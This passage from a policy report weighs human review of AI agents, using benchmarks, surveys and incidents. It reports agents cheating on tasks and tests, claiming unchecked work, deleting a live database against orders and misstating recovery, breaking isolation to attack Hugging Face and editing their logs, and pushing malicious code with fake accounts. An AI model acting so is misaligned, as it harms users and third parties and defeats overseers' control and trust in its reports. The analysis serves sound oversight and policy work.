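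Reviewers also reject good advice. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) describes evidence that American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendations in ways that harm defendants. If the judges had followed the recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people without reducing public safety. This evidence comes from court records rather than a controlled experiment, and judges may have good reasons to overrule the algorithm that it doesn't consider.

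A reviewer can therefore leave a company with more errors than it started with. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 10,000 payments wrong, and a clerk who must approve each one catches half of those. If the clerk also wrongly changes one in 500 of the 9,980 correct payments, that adds about 20 errors, for a total of 30. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*),

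where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the clerk catches, and *o* is the share of correct payments that the clerk spoils. Here the clerk would have to spoil fewer than about one correct payment in 1,000. As the agent improves, that threshold gets stricter.

Some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly holding a correct payment usually causes a delay, while stopping a payment to a fraudster may save thousands of pounds. Human review can therefore be worthwhile for large or unusual payments even if it would add errors to routine ones.

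### When review helps

Some experiments have made people better reviewers. ZEW describes one by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants recognised that an algorithm was biased after they got a simple explanation of it. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by a modest 13% when participants first took an inexpensive test of their own unconscious associations.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. For the manufacturer, this suggests using clerks where they outperform the agent, perhaps on disputed bills, rather than having them approve everything.

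Supervising an agent is harder than judging a single recommendation, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied this kind of supervision with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part at each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary as it was carried out. But people easily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

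The experimental sessions were short. A clerk who has approved thousands of correct payments will probably be less alert than a volunteer in a study, so the experiments may overstate how many errors a reviewer would catch after a year in the job.

### How often agents cheat

If the manufacturer removes the clerk, much more depends on how the agent behaves. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

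*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An invoice agent might similarly mark disputed bills as settled to clear a backlog.

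| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An approval would have to name the exact model version, not just "Claude" or "Gemini", because cheating rates differ between models that share a name. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and one Gemini 4 model cheated more than twice as often as another.

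The small differences near the top of the table are less informative. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, for at least 125 runs per model, so a rate of 0.8% could reflect cheating in very few of them. By the 3/*n* rule, even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true rate of up to 2.4%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A regulator could use results like these to rule out the worst models, but not to choose confidently between the best two.

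The ranking also depends on the hazard. Gray Swan separately tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email from a supposed supplier. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. For an agent that reads invoices from strangers, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than the cheating rate.

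Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps control of the results, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

### Whether instructions and reports can be trusted

The simplest safeguard is to tell an agent not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings than with no warning.

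Cheating also makes a model look more capable than it is. Without warnings, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts closer to office work, such as skipping a verification step. Among 13 models from four developers, the lowest rate was 0%, so cheating isn't inevitable on every set of tasks. But an agent that skips the check against the delivery record would still pay most invoices correctly, and an audit of payments alone might not reveal the skipped check.

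The finance staff can't rely entirely on the agent's own account either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text documents and compared their reports with the files they had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. When an agent overstated its work, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it covered every file. The list of payments that staff read at nine in the morning should therefore come from the bank and the accounting system.

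Questioning the agent afterwards isn't much better. The UK's AI Security Institute defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a test or doing something its rules explicitly prohibited. All five models it tested cheated at least once. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when the institute later asked about it.

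### Teams of agents

A company may also divide the work among several agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them to orders and a third paying them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. The study used five Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had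 to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent dividing it among eight coding agents, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 fewer of every 100 sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 percentage points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

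Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when somebody else could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because the link was much weaker in the news task and another AI model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts.

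| Change to the team | Result on the two software tasks |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Some improvement for two models on sepsis, otherwise unreliable |
| Agents reviewing each other's work | Unreliable, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| A written safety specification from the manager agent | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One agent named as safety lead | Helped several models, but unevenly |
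| Safety lead and written specification together | Most reliable, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on news |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other agents' work. Teams with both a lead and a written specification also did best at writing consulting proposals, at least with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task. An approval could require a similar role, but only as a way to organise the software, because no agent holds legal responsibility.

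Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

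For the manufacturer, these results favour a single agent that starts each night with no memory, because it can't learn shortcuts from another agent or from earlier nights. If the company uses a team of agents, it should remove rejected work from the shared records as well as block the payment.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Laboratory tasks leave out much of ordinary business, including customers who try to get things for free. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in the real world, ran a trial called Project Vend, in which an agent named Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over a messaging service. It kept notes on its cash balance because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text it could process at once.

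The shop lost money. The Decoder reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An invoice agent that made the same mistake could send money to a stranger, although a bank's list of approved accounts would probably block the payment.

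In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. The Decoder reported that the business expanded to New York and London and became profitable, with few loss-making weeks, and that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half under Cash. But Cash was lenient with refunds and credit, approving about eight requests for every one it refused.

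Claudius clearly improved, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and management at around the same time, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. If better tools caused most of the improvement, a company could get that benefit without waiting for a better model.

An agent that makes a profit in a friendly office may still give in to people who try to exploit it. Journalists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A fraudster would have a stronger motive than the journalists, who were testing the agent for fun.

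Later shops have had mixed results. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account of its first two weeks. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of another Andon Labs shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Many new shops run by people also fail, and neither trial compared the agent with a human manager running a similar business.

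### From test results to rates in use

Controlled experiments are much better than these trials at showing causes. In some of his experiments, Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, from rejected to accepted, so the new label must have caused more agents to copy the cheat. But the manufacturer can't use any of the experiments to predict how many payments its own agent will get wrong next year.

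How often an agent cheats depends on how often it has the opportunity as well as how often it takes it. If one invoice in 200 offered a tempting shortcut, the manufacturer's agent would encounter about one a night. If it behaved as in Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 would cheat about once every 24 nights, and one running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on most nights. If only one invoice in 20,000 offered a shortcut, both would cheat a hundredth as often. The tests can help in choosing between the models, but only records from real use can show how common the opportunities are.

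Even in tests, the measured rate of cheating depends on how carefully researchers look for it. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 33.0% in his own study. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The AI Security Institute likewise treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

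A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answers. Recognising the test led to more cheating in that case, but it could also lead to less. If a model recognised half of its test runs and never cheated in those, a measured cheating rate of 4% would mean a rate of 8% in the rest.

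The manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by experimenting on live invoices. For a month, it could send a random half of the agent's payments to a clerk for approval, let the other half go out within the usual limits, and have an auditor check both. This would directly measure what the company loses by removing the clerk. But at 200 payments a night and two errors per 1,000, each half would contain only about six wrong payments, so even a doubling of errors could easily be due to chance. Fifty manufacturers running the same trial would have about 300 wrong payments in each half, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter in the error rate.

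## Surveys and incidents from agents in use

Organisations publish few records of how their agents behave in real use. The available evidence is a few surveys, some usage data from one developer, and accounts of incidents that became public. It covers finance and AI laboratories more than it covers companies like the manufacturer.

### How far British financial firms let agents act

The best recent survey is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

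| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows because it may use several agents. The last row, at 2%, amounts to about two firms. If the second row, which covers agents that act within predefined rules, is also counted, the share of firms that let agents act without approval of each step is probably at least 46%. An agent that pays matched invoices below a cap acts within such rules, so the manufacturer might reasonably have ticked the second row.

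DIGIT reports that few firms would trust agents with the most sensitive work. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let them place trades, start payments or sign off decisions about customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades. Conventional algorithms have sent orders for decades, so the financial industry's caution seems to be about AI choosing the trade rather than about automation itself.

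Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer partly for that kind of reliance. Although 94% of firms had firm-wide policies or standards on AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

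Ninety-one of the firms that responded to the survey did not complete the part about agents. Those that did were describing their controls to their own regulators, so they had a reason to sound careful. The survey did not cover manufacturers, shops or law firms, which may well give agents more freedom because most have no regulator asking what their software does.

### What developers can see and what they disclose

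A developer can observe how customers use its agents instead of asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with software that other companies build on its models. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

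*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), without any regulator or employer necessarily deciding that they should. A regulatory approval that requires a person to confirm each action would have to withstand the same drift.

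These users are mostly programmers, who can read what the agent has written and usually undo it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it saw through its public interface were irreversible, but an invoice agent that uses Faster Payments would take an irreversible action every time it paid a bill. Anthropic also can't see how its rivals' customers use agents. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it included only interactive sessions, in which somebody was using the agent at the time, so an overnight agent with no human operator would not appear in it.

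Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments interpret its figures. According to the blogger ypyl's summary, *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), the company advises governments to make sure that people can intervene rather than to impose rigid controls. This is sensible for a programmer at a desk, but less useful for a manufacturer whose staff are asleep and can't intervene.

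Outsiders rely on developers for information about an agent before they use it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents and invited the developers to correct it. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

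A developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing, so a missing document doesn't prove that no test was done. The index also leaves out less prominent products and the agents that companies build for themselves. If the manufacturer rented one of the 25, it would have to ask the developer for the evidence or produce its own, whether or not the developer had tested the agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

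In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards off. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them, without instruction from any person, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

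OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some of those 198 were impossible. The agents had found a way to get correct answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

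The manufacturer can also give an agent an impossible task, such as clearing every invoice by morning when one has no matching order. Approval should therefore require that the agent have an acceptable way to leave work unfinished, and testers should check that the agent uses it.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May one team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July security staff repaired the service that the agents had misused, without realising how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. OpenAI began stopping the runs six days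 later, on 19 July, after another alert, and linked them to the attack the next day.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the late August version, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would suit an invoice agent's bank, which could hold payments until somebody explains the alert.

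The agents also altered the record of their actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, mostly in small trials. This is another reason for the manufacturer to rely on the bank's records rather than on a log that the agent can access.

METR's findings are strong evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. OpenAI set the period under review and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the omissions it notes.

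#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The state argues that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. It seeks a court order to change the company's conduct, $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

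Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The earlier alerts support that claim, although it was possible to see those warning signs without foreseeing an attack on another company. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

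The state is using general law after the event because OpenAI needed no permission to run the test. A permit would have given a regulator a narrower rule to enforce, such as a requirement to keep monitoring on. California's DMV could restrict Waymo's freeway driving without proving a nuisance, and the restriction took effect immediately.

### The UK institute's test

On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute flagged data leaving a test system by an unusual route. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and the institute then stopped all related tests. One of the agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts to press its volunteer maintainer to accept the change. CyberScoop reported that agents took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs across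 two models. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so no technical barrier failed. It had relied on the models' training to keep them away from uninvolved people, in effect treating good behaviour as an operating limit. It told Cyber Daily that, previously, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

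The institute could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, according to SecurityWeek. Better labelling might have helped if the agent thought the project was part of the exercise, but telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks when the institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). An instruction alone would therefore have been a poor safeguard, and blocking the agent from sending anything to outside projects would have been better.

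### A deleted company database

An agent can damage a business without being hacked. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an American company that sells coding tools. According to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and recovered it.

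Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did. The episode also shows why the deployer shouldn't ask the agent how to recover from its own mistake.

| | Hugging Face break-in | UK institute's test | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a named responsible party? | OpenAI ran the tests, but its account names no individual | The institute ran the tests | Nobody beforehand; Replit apologised afterwards |
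| Were operating limits set? | Yes, isolation from the internet and from other agents | Few, because internet access was intentional | Yes, but only as an instruction |
| Did they hold? | No | The models' training did not restrain them in 10 runs | No |
| Who could stop the agent? | OpenAI's staff, who first decided not to; Hugging Face could cut off access | The institute's staff, who did so after an alert | Lemkin, but only after the deletion |

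In each case someone could answer for the agents, so naming that person on a form would have changed little. Whether that person had a duty to act on an alert would have mattered more. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff did not have clear rules before.

OpenAI's case also complicates the advice to use technical limits instead of instructions, because its isolation was technical and the agents got through it. A bank's payment cap would be harder for an invoice agent to reach because another company enforces it, though Hugging Face was also a separate company. The manufacturer's conditions would be safer than those in OpenAI's test. An ordinary business would rarely set its agent a hacking problem, and it would normally keep the developer's safeguards on. OpenAI found that the instructions and software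 it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

### Starting with low-risk tasks

In 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published voluntary joint guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

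Lemkin's experience suggests that organisations should judge an agent's risk by what it can do rather than by the task they give it. His agent had the harmless-sounding task of building a small application, but it could also delete live records. Similarly, reading invoices is a low-risk task only if the agent cannot access the payment system while it reads them.

The manufacturer could begin with an agent that matches invoices to orders and proposes payments. It might then let the agent pay bills under £500 from familiar suppliers, and raise the limit only after an audit. Utah is removing doctors from prescription renewals in a similar way. The weakness of any gradual approach is that success with easy work is little evidence of success with hard cases. A thousand correct payments for stationery wouldn't justify letting the agent pay a new supplier £50,000. Each step requires evidence from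 the kind of work the agent would do next, gathered while a clerk still checks that work.

### Who has to report an incident

In American aviation, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. It must do the same after certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody of them. The board can demand evidence, and its job is to find the cause rather than to punish anyone. NASA runs a separate confidential reporting scheme for near misses, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty.

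No comparable duty covers AI agents in general. The duties that exist depend on the kind of company, the kind of data or the amount of harm.

| Rule | Who must report | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accident notification | The aircraft's operator | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
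| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| UK data protection law | The organisation in charge of the personal data | Personal data breaches likely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible |

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack in July did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack might qualify on that ground, though lawyers could dispute it.

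SB 53 would not cover the Replit deletion or an invoice agent that paid £400,000 to a fraudster. An agent that told a supplier what a competing supplier charges would probably not trigger data protection law, because prices aren't usually personal data. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use. The manufacturer might tell its bank, its insurer and perhaps the police, but none of them would be collecting statistics on agents.

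METR has called for independent investigations after incidents like OpenAI's, including into whether the developer's planned fixes address the root cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also relies on developers to invite it in, unlike the NTSB, which doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate. METR acknowledges it was aware that its work on Hugging Face might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

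Developers that admit failures to investigators also take a legal risk. According to Xinhua, California says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state may be right to treat the difference as evidence of deception, but other developers will notice that the larger number came from OpenAI and is now in a complaint against it. A reporting scheme could reduce this risk by protecting prompt reports of minor failures and punishing concealment heavily.

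### What missing reports do to an estimate

If a regulator receives *N* reports from companies whose agents made *E* payments, and companies report a share *q* of all bad payments, the true rate of bad payments is

*N* / (*q* × *E*).

Suppose companies report 12 bad payments out of a million. The true rate is about one in 42,000 if they report half of their bad payments, and about one in 1,700 if they report one in fifty. The reports alone are not enough to determine which rate is right. Regulators currently know neither *q* nor *E* for agents at work in ordinary businesses.

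Trends in reports can mislead as well. If the real number of bad payments fell from 100 to 50 while the share reported rose from 10% to 40%, reports would double from 10 to 20. The agents would look worse even though both they and the reporting had improved. For the same reason, comparing companies by their reports would penalise those that look hardest for faults.

The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. The July attack could be one incident, or 700 if each agent involved counts separately, out of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. An insurer would probably want to treat it as one event because the agents copied each other, while a researcher studying how often agents misbehave would want the larger number. Surveys are also vague about what counts as an incident. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a finding by AvePoint, a software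 vendor, that 88% of organisations had at least one agent-related security incident in the past year. That might include anything from a stolen database to an employee pasting a document into the wrong tool, and AvePoint sells products to deal with such problems.

An auditor can sometimes estimate how many errors nobody has reported by comparing two separate sources. Suppose the manufacturer's audit finds 40 wrong payments in a year, its suppliers complain about 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The audit caught 12 of the suppliers' 30, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all wrong payments, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 went unnoticed.

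The method assumes that the two sources find errors independently. If both tend to catch the large, obvious ones, the estimate will be too low. A random audit avoids most of this problem, but only if the manufacturer has to do one and report both how many payments it checked and how many were wrong.
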